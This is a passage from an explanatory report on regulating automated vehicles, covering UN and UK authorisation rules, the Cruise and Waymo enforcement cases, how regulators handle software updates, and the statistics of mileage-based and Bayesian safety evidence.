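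The regulator needs enough skilled people to challenge the argument and clear criteria for accepting it. Sujan and colleagues found that many industries had defined such criteria poorly and had put more effort into teaching people to write safety cases than to review them. Greenwell's results suggest using at least two independent reviewers for the most important arguments. Where a regulator can't meet these conditions, detailed rules are probably safer, provided the systems are similar enough for the same rules to fit and the industry has enough experience to know what to require.

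## How are driverless vehicles authorised, and who answers for them?

Detailed rules have worked well for cars because regulators have decades of crashes to learn from. Regulators can specify how quickly a car must stop or how bright its headlamps must be. Such rules are harder to write for an *automated driving system*, the hardware and software that does all the driving with nobody watching the road. Its safety depends on how it responds to other people, and no one can list every situation it will meet. Governments have therefore started to ask for safety cases.

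In Europe, Japan and many other places, a new model of car also needs *type approval*, which certifies that a design, and every unit built to it, meets technical requirements. An authority examines a sample, and the manufacturer can then sell copies. A laboratory test can show how bright a headlamp will be anywhere, but a driverless car that drives well in one city may not drive well in another.

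### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Countries voted on the same requirements under two treaties, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. Members of a 1958 agreement approved a UN Regulation, which lets a vehicle approved in one member country go on sale in the others without further checks. Members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States, Canada and China, approved a Global Technical Regulation, which doesn't provide this mutual recognition. Each of these 1998 members is expected to start bringing the rules into its national law or explain in writing why it can't.

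The UN Regulation is not yet in force. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) lists it as draft Regulation No. [185]. Members have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that it would take about a month.

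The rules rely more on the manufacturer's organisation and argument than on strict tests with a pass mark, as Japan's representative told the forum in March (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A manufacturer must have a safety management system that covers the whole life of the automated driving system, and auditors check it. The manufacturer must write a safety case to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk.

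The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and each partly makes up for the others' weaknesses. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will stop for a road worker who steps out from behind a lorry. In simulation, engineers can repeat this a million times with different speeds, lighting and clothing, but the results depend on how realistic the simulated cameras and worker are. On a track, the car has real sensors and brakes, but staff can stage only a few hundred versions with a dummy. On public roads, the car meets situations nobody thought to stage, but engineers can't arrange for a real worker to step in front of it. The manufacturer must therefore show that its test environments, including the simulator, are credible.

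After the vehicles go on sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring them and report on how they perform. Each vehicle must carry a safety data recorder. The January draft of the rules also let authorities order audits or extra tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Mutual recognition saves manufacturers from repeating the process in every country, but it makes each country depend on the reviewers in the others. Switzerland asked whether an authority that merely receives an approval needs the competence the regulation requires. The British representative replied that only the authority granting the approval does. A manufacturer with a weak safety case would have a reason to apply wherever the reviewers were least likely to notice the weakness, though no one has yet had the chance to do this.

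Reviewers will also have to decide what makes an argument good enough. The forum is preparing a guidance document, which it may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The regulation could take effect about two months earlier. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as proof that the technology is safe.

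### As safe as which driver?

The UN rules require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Britain has proposed the same standard, worded as "careful and competent". *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK government consultation published in June, explains how the government arrived at this standard.

The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had offered three possible standards for automated vehicles. They could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The people they consulted agreed on little except that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful driver standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some wanted a higher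 standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

The average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The careful and competent driver is a higher standard, but it doesn't refer to a specific person, so regulators need some way to recognise one. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a comparison with drivers who would qualify to train as driving examiners. Britain has instead listed behaviours in ten draft safety principles: obeying traffic law, keeping control, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, driving predictably, improving safety for everyone, taking care around vulnerable people, responding to the emergency services, staying within the system's limits and suiting the territory where it will drive.

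The government rejected a numerical target, such as half as many collisions as human drivers, although one would be easier to check in principle. It did so because trials in Britain will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some time (the next section works through the mileage needed). Crash rates also vary between types of road, and police records miss some collisions. Crash figures only become available after the decision to let the vehicles onto the road.

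These are good reasons not to use a numerical standard as the entry test. They are weaker once thousands of vehicles are in use, when the government will have to report on the fleet's performance every year. The government also assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. This assumption needs evidence, because a machine can pass an examiner's test and still make mistakes that no examiner would think to look for.

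A manufacturer can also meet a standard based on a careful human driver without fitting a cheap extra sensor that would prevent more deaths. Under ALARP it would have to fit the sensor. The FDA's comparison of a new infusion pump with an older one has the same limitation. Under the sixth draft principle, vehicles should seek to minimise risk to everyone on the road, which partly addresses the problem.

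### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Type approval is a check that a vehicle meets technical requirements. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle in Great Britain will need a separate authorisation before it can drive itself on the road, and the government will keep regulating it afterwards.

To be authorised, a vehicle must pass the *self-driving test*. Its maker must intend a particular feature to let it travel autonomously, and the feature must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A car doesn't qualify if its driver must keep watching the road, even if it does all the steering. Under the Act, "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The transport secretary must pay particular regard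 to the safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle passes.

An authorisation covers named features in stated places and circumstances. It might allow one model of vehicle to drive itself on motorways in dry weather but not in town. Engineers call the places and conditions in which a system is designed and permitted to work its *operational design domain*. This serves the same purpose as the context box for the train door.

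Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or the company that developed the driving software. The entity must be of good repute, in good financial standing and able to do the job competently. It is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test for as long as the vehicle is in use. The transport secretary can refuse a well-designed car because the company behind it is untrustworthy or short of money, much as ONR can refuse a nuclear licence.

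Some vehicles will have a *user-in-charge*, the Act's term for a person in the driving seat who can take over. Others will carry only passengers, or nobody, and will also need a licensed operator, which has to pass similar tests of repute, finances and competence. One company may be both the entity and the operator, as a robotaxi firm probably would be.

| Who | Responsibility | What could go wrong |
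|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | The vehicle continues to drive safely and legally | Cars misread a new kind of temporary speed sign |
| Licensed operator | Someone detects problems on a journey with no user-in-charge, and deals with them | A car stops across a tramline and nobody responds |
| User-in-charge | Taking over when the vehicle asks, and duties other than driving, such as insurance | The person ignores a request to take over |
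| Insurer | Paying people the vehicle injures, then recovering the money from whoever was at fault | The insurer and the manufacturer dispute the cause |

The insurer's liability comes from an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Under that Act, an injured pedestrian does not have to prove that the software was defective.

While the system is driving, the user-in-charge, who sits in the driving seat, can't be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives. If the vehicle runs a red light, for example, the user-in-charge has committed no offence. The immunity ends if the vehicle signals them to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed. Passengers in a vehicle with no user-in-charge don't need the immunity, because nobody could mistake them for the driver.

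The regulator deals with the company instead. If a vehicle does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the regulator can order the company to correct the problem, make amends to those affected or pay a penalty. It can also change the authorisation, or suspend or withdraw it, which could take the company's whole fleet off the road.

All this depends on the regulator knowing what happened. The Act makes it a crime for a company to give false or misleading information about safety, or to withhold information it should have provided. An aggravated form of the offence covers cases involving death or serious injury. The Act also provides for each company to nominate an individual responsible for the information, and prosecutors can charge that person too. The Ministry of Defence similarly put named officers in charge of air safety after the loss of the Nimrod.

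Separate inspectors will investigate serious incidents to learn how to prevent the next one, without assigning blame. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch works the same way. When it investigated the missing speed limits on the Cambrian lines, engineers from several companies had to explain mistakes they had made years before, and they might have been more guarded with a prosecutor.

As of June 2026, Britain's authorisation system was not yet operating. The safety principles were still a draft, and the government had not yet consulted on the details of how it would authorise vehicles. Until it authorises a vehicle, there is no self-driving entity to sanction, no operator to license and no user-in-charge with immunity. Ministers said in 2025 that they aimed to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027. Meanwhile, companies can run trials and limited pilots under other rules.

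### Cruise: a company that lost its permits

California has already had to hold a driverless taxi company to account. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran her over and stopped on top of her. Its software wrongly registered a collision from the side. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after such a collision, so it drove towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

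In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that one standard manoeuvre meant to be safe, such as pulling over after a crash, can't be safe in every complicated situation. In safety-case terms, Cruise had assumed that its car would correctly identify what it had hit.

Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV later stated that the company had shown it a video ending when the car first stopped, and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, on the grounds that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger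 services, suspended Cruise's permission the same day.

Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate, and published the findings in January 2024. Staff had tried to play the full video to several regulators, but poor internet connections had interrupted it. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, because they expected the video to make it clear. The lawyers found no proof that anyone had meant to deceive the regulators, but they criticised their client for poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Koopman points out that safety recommendations were outside the investigators' remit. Making such recommendations would have been the main job of an independent no-blame inspector.

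The company's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had also omitted the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It paid another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of submitting a false report, and $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission. These sums were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise, and losing the permits mattered far more. Cruise never resumed carrying passengers without a driver, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis.

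So even a large company can face a real threat of losing its permission. But the DMV learned of the dragging because a different agency had seen the whole video, and it might have found out much later if Cruise had dealt with only one regulator. A serious penalty also gives a company a strong motive to hide bad news. The British offence of withholding safety information is meant to make hiding it riskier than disclosing it. That offence would have suited the Cruise staff's silence, though a company might cite the broken internet connection in its defence.

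### What California and the federal government ask for

California has since tightened its rules. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the DMV completed new regulations on 28 April 2026 that apply to all manufacturers and open the state to driverless lorries. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, a company must test first with a safety driver in the vehicle and then without one before it can apply to the DMV for approval to run a commercial service. It must drive at least 50,000 test miles at each stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and submit a structured safety case covering hardware, software and its readiness to operate.

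The new rules also give the regulator more ways to respond when something goes wrong. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the department can limit the size of a company's fleet or restrict where, how fast and in what weather it drives. A regulator that can only shut a company down may hesitate to do so over a near miss. Police had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law, but under a state law that took effect in July 2026, they can send the manufacturer a notice of the violation.

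The US federal government does not approve cars before they go on sale. NHTSA sets safety standards, manufacturers certify their own compliance, and NHTSA can later investigate and require recalls. A driverless car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals can meet the existing standards without any federal official reviewing an argument about how it drives. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency began work in March on performance standards for automated systems.

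Those standards may have little in common with a safety case. American law requires a federal vehicle standard to be objective, with test procedures that let a manufacturer confirm that it complies. Whether a safety case is convincing is a matter of judgment. The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation, which has a safety case at its centre, but NHTSA would have to find a way to turn the regulation into a standard a court would uphold.

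NHTSA does require crash reports. Companies reported 517 crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025. Calculating a crash rate from this number requires knowing how far the vehicles drove. California's new rules require companies to report their mileage, which should make its figures more useful.

In May 2026 a US House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that would require manufacturers of driverless lorries and buses to show, through a documented safety case, that their vehicles are at least as safe as human-driven ones. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the bill, though its title overstates how far the bill had got. The SELF DRIVE Act, the leading bill on driverless vehicles more generally, also calls for safety cases. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety,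 a consumer group, objected that companies would not routinely have to submit them to the government, as Smart Cities Dive reported. NHS organisations, for comparison, often went without their required safety cases when no central body checked for them.

### Waymo: a good record and a freeway ban

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars entered a stretch of Route 101 south of San Francisco that was closed for construction, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Around the same time, another Waymo car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back the vehicles behind them. On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

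KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the California DMV had banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. After similar incidents on 18 May, the DMV had imposed restrictions and Waymo had made corrections and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles, but the incidents recurred. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its latest corrections work. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that Waymo also stopped using freeways in the other states where it had offered freeway rides, although the Californian order did not require this. Its cars continued to drive on city streets.

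Waymo's crash record is very good. The British consultation cites the company's peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, which found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports a more recent analysis of over 270 million miles, up to June 2026, which found 82% fewer injury crashes.

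Waymo produced both analyses. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims, but it also used Waymo's data. Waymo's involvement doesn't make the figures wrong, and a few doubtful classifications couldn't explain such large differences. But the result depends on the human comparison, which Waymo chose. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, for instance, so researchers have to estimate how many there were.

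The comparison is also with human drivers in general, while the UN and British standards refer to careful and competent ones. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much safer careful drivers are, but suppose for illustration that they have 40% as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver. A fleet with 82% fewer crashes than average has 18% as many, which is less than half the careful driver's rate. A company with 50% fewer crashes than average could truthfully advertise that it was twice as safe as human drivers, yet it would have 25% more crashes than careful ones. Waymo's margin is large enough to pass under most plausible figures, but its competitors' margins may not be.

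Waymo can have this record and still be an imminent hazard on freeways. The record covers all its driving, most of which has been on city streets, because Waymo only opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A crash rate, like a safety case, applies only to the setting it came from. Waymo also said that nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents, so they don't appear in the injury figures. A count of injuries would also have missed the earlier trains that passed the red signal at Ladbroke Grove.

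The incidents count as failures under the British draft principles, which expect a vehicle to obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks and respond to instructions from the emergency services. The crash rate does not measure these failures, but it helps in judging how much weight to give them. If passengers who could no longer use Waymo's freeway service drove themselves instead, some of them would crash. The DMV's order was narrow enough to take account of this, since it stopped only the driving that had gone wrong.

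The DMV acted this time after near misses, whereas in 2023 it had acted against Cruise after a woman was badly hurt. But its first attempt to fix the construction-zone problem had failed within six months, and workers behind the cones were exposed to the same hazard again.

### An experiment on the public?

Those workers had not agreed to take part. In *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026), Magnus Eriksson of Lund University argues that European approval of driverless vehicles generally works this way. Eriksson studied EU Regulation 2022/1426, Europe's first type approval rules for automated driving systems, which came before the UN rules but have much in common with them.

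Traditional type approval assumes that an authority can find out in advance how a product will behave. Eriksson thinks this is impossible for automated driving. Other researchers had described several ways an algorithm can be opaque to outsiders. Eriksson adds that a car's behaviour also emerges from its encounters with other people and the physical world, so inspectors could not fully predict it even with access to all the code.

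He finds that European regulators responded in three ways. They limited where the vehicles may drive, using the operational design domain. They tested how the whole system behaves in chosen scenarios, instead of examining each component as they once would have. And they moved much of the checking onto public roads, through road tests and monitoring after sale. In his view, testing never really ends as a result, and the public have become its subjects. Approval allows the vehicle onto the road without settling whether it is safe, and the authorities then adjust the rules and the technology as they go.

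The description is accurate, and it also fits the UN rules, which include in-service reporting. It is less clear that this is a fault. A regulator who insisted on settling every doubt beforehand would never approve a driverless car, because some dangers only appear in traffic. If the cars are safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road also harms people, though nobody can identify which people. The British government says it has not set its standard higher partly because doing so would delay the benefits. Learner drivers also practise on public roads without asking other road users for consent.

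A learner's bad habits affect only one car, though, whereas every vehicle in a fleet may have the same software fault. Three Waymo cars, for example, entered the same closure. A learner also has an instructor with a second brake pedal, so the comparison supports letting driverless vehicles learn on the road only if someone limits the danger while they do.

NHTSA has tried to build such limits into the exemptions it grants to vehicles that don't meet federal standards, such as those without a steering wheel. It used to fix the conditions for a vehicle's whole life. It now pairs each exemption with an *operational authorisation*, which initially covers what the system can already do, perhaps low-speed driving in a small area. The company can ask to expand the authorisation as the system improves, and NHTSA can change the terms if safety problems appear. The process resembles ONR's hold points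 for reactors, but NHTSA emphasises speed and sees faster processing of applications as one advantage.

This answers part of Eriksson's criticism. A small fleet on slow streets can hurt fewer people while engineers find its mistakes, and a regulator can require good results there before allowing anything faster. His point about consent remains unanswered, because the people on those streets still had no choice. The authority's power to change the terms is also not enough by itself. Someone has to report the mistakes honestly, which Cruise failed to do, and the corrections have to work, which Waymo's did not in the summer of 2026.

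## What happens to an approval when the system changes?

Waymo's driverless taxis entered construction zones in May 2026, and did so again in November after the company had corrected them. A correction changes an approved system. If the regulator examines the change as thoroughly as it examined the original system, taxis with the known fault stay on the road longer. If nobody examines it, the approval may soon apply to a version that is no longer in use.

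Regulators have three main ways to handle changes to an approved system. They can require the company to seek approval again for each significant change, approve a range of changes in advance, or let the company make changes and step in if the results are bad.

### Asking again when a change is significant

European railways decide whether a change is significant using a test from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which Britain kept after leaving the EU. The company that wants to make the change, called the *proposer*, first considers whether the change affects safety at all. If it does, the proposer weighs six criteria. The table applies them to the train door from the first section, supposing the supplier now offers controller version 2.2, which uses satellite positioning as well as the speed sensor and the beacon.

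| Criterion | Question for the proposer | The train door |
|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | What is the credible worst case, allowing for safeguards outside the system? | A door opens at speed and a passenger falls out |
| Novelty | Is the change new to the industry, or to this company? | Other railways do this already, but this one never has |
| Complexity | How complicated is the change? | The software must reconcile three sources of data instead of two |
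| Monitoring | Can the company monitor the changed system throughout its life, and intervene? | Trains record every door opening, and staff check the records weekly |
| Reversibility | Can the company go back to the old system? | Engineers can reload version 2.1 overnight |
| Additionality | Is the change significant when added to recent ones that the company judged minor? | The railway replaced the speed sensor last spring |

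The criteria conflict here because a failure could kill someone, but the railway could spot trouble and go back to the old software quickly. The Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2023) acknowledges that the regulation doesn't rank the criteria or set thresholds. The regulation does forbid companies to split a significant change into small ones to avoid the test.

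If the proposer decides that the change is not significant, it follows its own safety procedures and records its reasons. A significant change must go through a formal risk process, which an independent assessor checks. The national regulator gets involved only where another law requires it, such as when a train needs a new authorisation. The assessor has no power to question the proposer's decision about significance, although the Office of Rail and Road may check how a company reached it.

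A company therefore decides for itself whether a change is significant enough to need an independent assessment, which it would have to pay for. In a review for the EU's railway agency, *Report on the Return of EXperience (REX)*, Jovicic (2018) found that companies classed only 2 to 5% of changes as significant. Jovicic called the concept "completely misused". Companies disliked the cost of an assessor and feared exposing internal problems to an outsider. Some thought that if they kept the required record, they didn't have to do anything else.

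Only 38 of the 115 organisations the agency consulted replied, and 21 of those were assessment bodies, which get more work when companies class more changes as significant. A low percentage does not prove misuse, because most changes to a railway are small. The written justifications are better evidence. Jovicic reports that they were usually very poor or missing, and that different people in the same company could reach different decisions about the same change. The agency still saw no urgent need to rewrite the regulation, because companies with experience of risk management were applying it well. It recommended training and warned of a shortage of qualified people.

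American medical device makers also decide for themselves, at first, whether a change needs a new 510(k) clearance. Becton Dickinson changed its Alaris infusion pump after the FDA had cleared it, without getting the changes cleared. The company stopped most sales of the pump in 2020, and the FDA did not clear an updated version until July 2023. Hospitals kept using the pumps they already had. By the time a regulator discovers an unapproved change, withdrawing the product may be more dangerous than leaving it in use.

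### Approving changes in advance

Software that learns from data poses this problem constantly, because its maker will want to retrain it as more data arrives. The FDA lets the maker of an AI-enabled device submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the application for the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out the changes described in it without a new application for each one.

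The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes; the method for developing, testing and releasing them; and an assessment of their impact. The table shows what these might contain for a hypothetical device, a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's queue.

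| Part of the plan | Entry for the X-ray program |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain the program once a year on X-rays from more hospitals, and extend it to two more makes of X-ray machine |
| Method | Test each new version on X-rays that the developers have not used for training, including 300 collapsed lungs from each make of machine. Release it only if it finds at least 90% of them on every make, with no more false alarms than the current version |
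| Impact assessment | Retraining could raise the average score but make the program worse at small collapses. Extra false alarms could delay other urgent patients. The maker explains how the tests would reveal each problem |

If the maker later wanted to use the program on children, or use it to inform doctors that a lung was healthy, the plan would not cover the change.

This improves on the railway test because the regulator and the company agree on the pass mark before either knows how the new version will perform. But with 300 collapsed lungs in the test, a version whose true detection rate is only 88% would still reach the 90% mark about one time in six. A developer who kept adjusting the program and testing it on the same X-rays would probably pass eventually by luck. The FDA reviewer would need to ask how many attempts the plan allows and whether each one uses new X-rays.

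A plan also covers only changes the maker can foresee, so it suits annual retraining better than an urgent repair to an unexpected fault, such as Waymo's in the construction zones.

### Watching the results

A regulator can instead let the company change the system freely, monitor it in use and intervene if it gets worse. How well this works depends on how common the harm is. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, gives the American rates for 2013 as 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet with the same rates covered 5 million miles a week, an update that doubled both would raise reported injuries from about four a week to about eight, and deaths from about one every 18 weeks to one every nine.

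The regulator would notice the increase in injuries within about a month, when there would have been around 31 instead of the expected 15. The increase in deaths would take far longer to notice. After a year, there would have been about six deaths instead of the expected three, and an unchanged fleet would have a 7% chance of six or more.

The company could limit the harm by giving the update to a twentieth of the fleet first. But those cars would take 80 weeks to drive as far as the whole fleet drives in four, so the regulator would learn more slowly. Near misses are more common than injuries and give an earlier warning, as they did on California's freeways, but they are a less reliable measure of safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that a falling rate of take-overs by human safety drivers can help a company plan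 its testing but shouldn't be the direct basis for a decision about safety.

### What Britain and the UN have left open

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does not settle which updates need prior permission. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a Department for Transport call for evidence that ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026, asked what processes should ensure that authorised vehicles continue to meet the legal standard (Question 19). It also asked how the authorisation system should manage changes to software or functions, and when a vehicle should need reauthorisation (Question 20). It gave no preferred answer to either question.

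A company that wants to add motorways to the places where its cars may drive themselves is clearly asking for a different authorisation. A software update that changes how the cars behave in places they already drive is harder to classify, because the wording of the authorisation can stay the same. Requiring reauthorisation for every such update would delay urgent repairs. But if no update required it, a car authorised in 2027 might have almost none of its original software by 2032 and still be driving under the same authorisation.

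The Department for Transport also asked how to tell the person in the driving seat when an authorisation changes. A robotaxi passenger doesn't need to know, but a user-in-charge might switch on a feature that the regulator suspended the night before. Under the Act, users keep their immunity from prosecution if they could not reasonably have known about the change, but this doesn't stop the car from driving itself.

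The United Nations working group on automated driving has also put off part of the problem. In May 2026, a month before countries adopted the global rules, its list of topics for future work included "system updates and thresholds", according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The group's parent body was seeking a three-year extension of its mandate. The list also included a review of mutual recognition, which affects updates because if one country's authority treats an update as minor, the updated cars may also be on the road in countries whose authorities would have wanted to examine it.

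### How many miles without a death?

Any rule about updates must specify how much of the old evidence still counts. For driverless cars, much of that evidence is mileage, and simple mathematics is enough to calculate how many miles a company needs.

Let r be the probability of a death in any one mile. If miles are independent of each other and r never changes, the probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below r, the company must drive so far that a car with rate r would have had at most a 1 − C chance of such a clean record. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

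n = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the number of failure-free miles the company needs is about 3 divided by the rate per mile it wants to rule out. To show that its cars cause fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it needs 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same formula, 5,000 tests of the train door without a failure support the claim that it fails less than once in about 1,700 attempts.

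The 95% means that cars no safer than human drivers would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the cars are safer than human drivers.

The requirement grows quickly under more realistic conditions. One death during the test would raise it to about 435 million miles. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, a company would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing that they were safer, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

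Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that driverless cars were safe enough before the public used them. They called for regulation designed to change, with pilot studies to gather evidence, scheduled reviews and revised requirements.

### Why an update can reset the count

The formula holds only if r stays constant, but an update can raise or lower it. A new version might recognise traffic cones better and cyclists worse, and the old version's safe miles around cyclists would not reveal this. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore allows test miles to support a reliability claim only if the cars drove them on the same version of the software.

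If applied strictly, this rule makes the target almost unreachable. The imaginary fleet above drives 65 million miles in three months, so if it gets a new version every quarter, no version reaches 275 million. A quarter without a death would show with 95% confidence only that the current version causes fewer than 4.6 deaths per 100 million miles, about four times the human rate. Waymo's cars have driven about as far as the formula requires, but the company corrected them along the way, so the total spans more than one version.

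*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, agrees that the assumption of no change is "normally wrong" but uses it to check companies' claims. If a company has driven too few miles to support its claim even when miles from before the system changed are counted, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

### Carrying some of the evidence over

Most updates leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged, so discarding all the evidence from earlier miles after every update seems wasteful. Zhao and colleagues use *conservative Bayesian inference* to still count some of the evidence from those miles.

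In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor gives a probability to every possible failure rate before testing, then revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. The starting probabilities are called the *prior*. When failures are extremely rare, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors could defend a complete one. The conservative method needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% sure that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver." Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer.

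With no deaths so far, the worst case is that a car which misses the target is only just more dangerous than a human driver. A much more dangerous car would soon reveal itself, but this one could drive a long way before killing anyone. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car meets its target. For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, so the clean record has to be 2.1 times as probable for the good car as for the bad one. With p as the human death rate per mile and ε as the target rate:

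n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

The 69 million miles is a quarter of the 275 million required by the standard formula. The reduction comes entirely from the assessor's initial confidence, which might rest on simple backup systems that engineers can verify thoroughly. An assessor who began only 10% sure would need 476 million miles. Under the method's formula, a single death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to nearly 1.6 billion, because the assessor could no longer rule out that a good car would almost never have killed anyone.

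For an update, the assessor adds a second statement, such as "I am 99% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one." In the worst case, there are then three possibilities:

| Possibility | Probability if 99% sure | Probability if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions meet the target | 89% | 70% |
| Both versions are slightly worse than a human driver | 10% | 10% |
| The old version is almost perfect, and the new one is slightly worse than a human driver | 1% | 20% |

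Miles the old version drove without a death are evidence against the middle possibility but not the last one, which only the new version's own driving can test. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, the new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain it is no worse than the old one, about 19 million if the assessor is 99% sure, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure.

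The last figure is, surprisingly, higher than the 69 million miles a brand-new car would need. Zhao and colleagues explain that the brand-new car's assessor had direct grounds for being 90% sure that it met the target, but the updated car's assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than its predecessor. A company can restore some of those direct grounds by repeating its design checks on the updated car, and this may save more miles than citing its record.

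### How sure can anyone be that an update is no worse?

Regulators often rely on a belief of this kind without putting a number on it. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) give two examples, the FDA's test of substantial equivalence and a French rule that changes to a railway must leave it at least as safe as before. They found that nobody had worked out what such beliefs imply mathematically.

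Even a small doubt about whether a replacement is as reliable as the original can greatly raise the cautious estimate of its failure rate. Suppose a reactor's old shutdown system fails once in every 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99% sure that its replacement is no worse. Before any tests of the replacement, the most cautious estimate is that it fails about once in 100 demands. The engineers' confidence doesn't limit how bad the replacement could be if they are wrong, so the cautious assumption is that it would then fail every time.

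Littlewood and colleagues warn regulators against treating a new system as a copy of the old one, even when engineers are certain that the new one is better. Suppose engineers thought the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 demands. They now know that the new system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 1,000, so it is plainly better. But 1,000 clean tests would almost rule out a fault that appears once in 100 demands, while a fault that appears once in 1,000 would still be quite plausible. An assessor who reused the old system's prior after those tests would underestimate the new system's expected failure rate by a factor of more than 600.

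The same mathematics applies when only the system's surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. In their example, dangerous conditions make up 14% of situations in winter and 9% in summer, so they assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse. They also assume 80% confidence, in each season, that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 situations.

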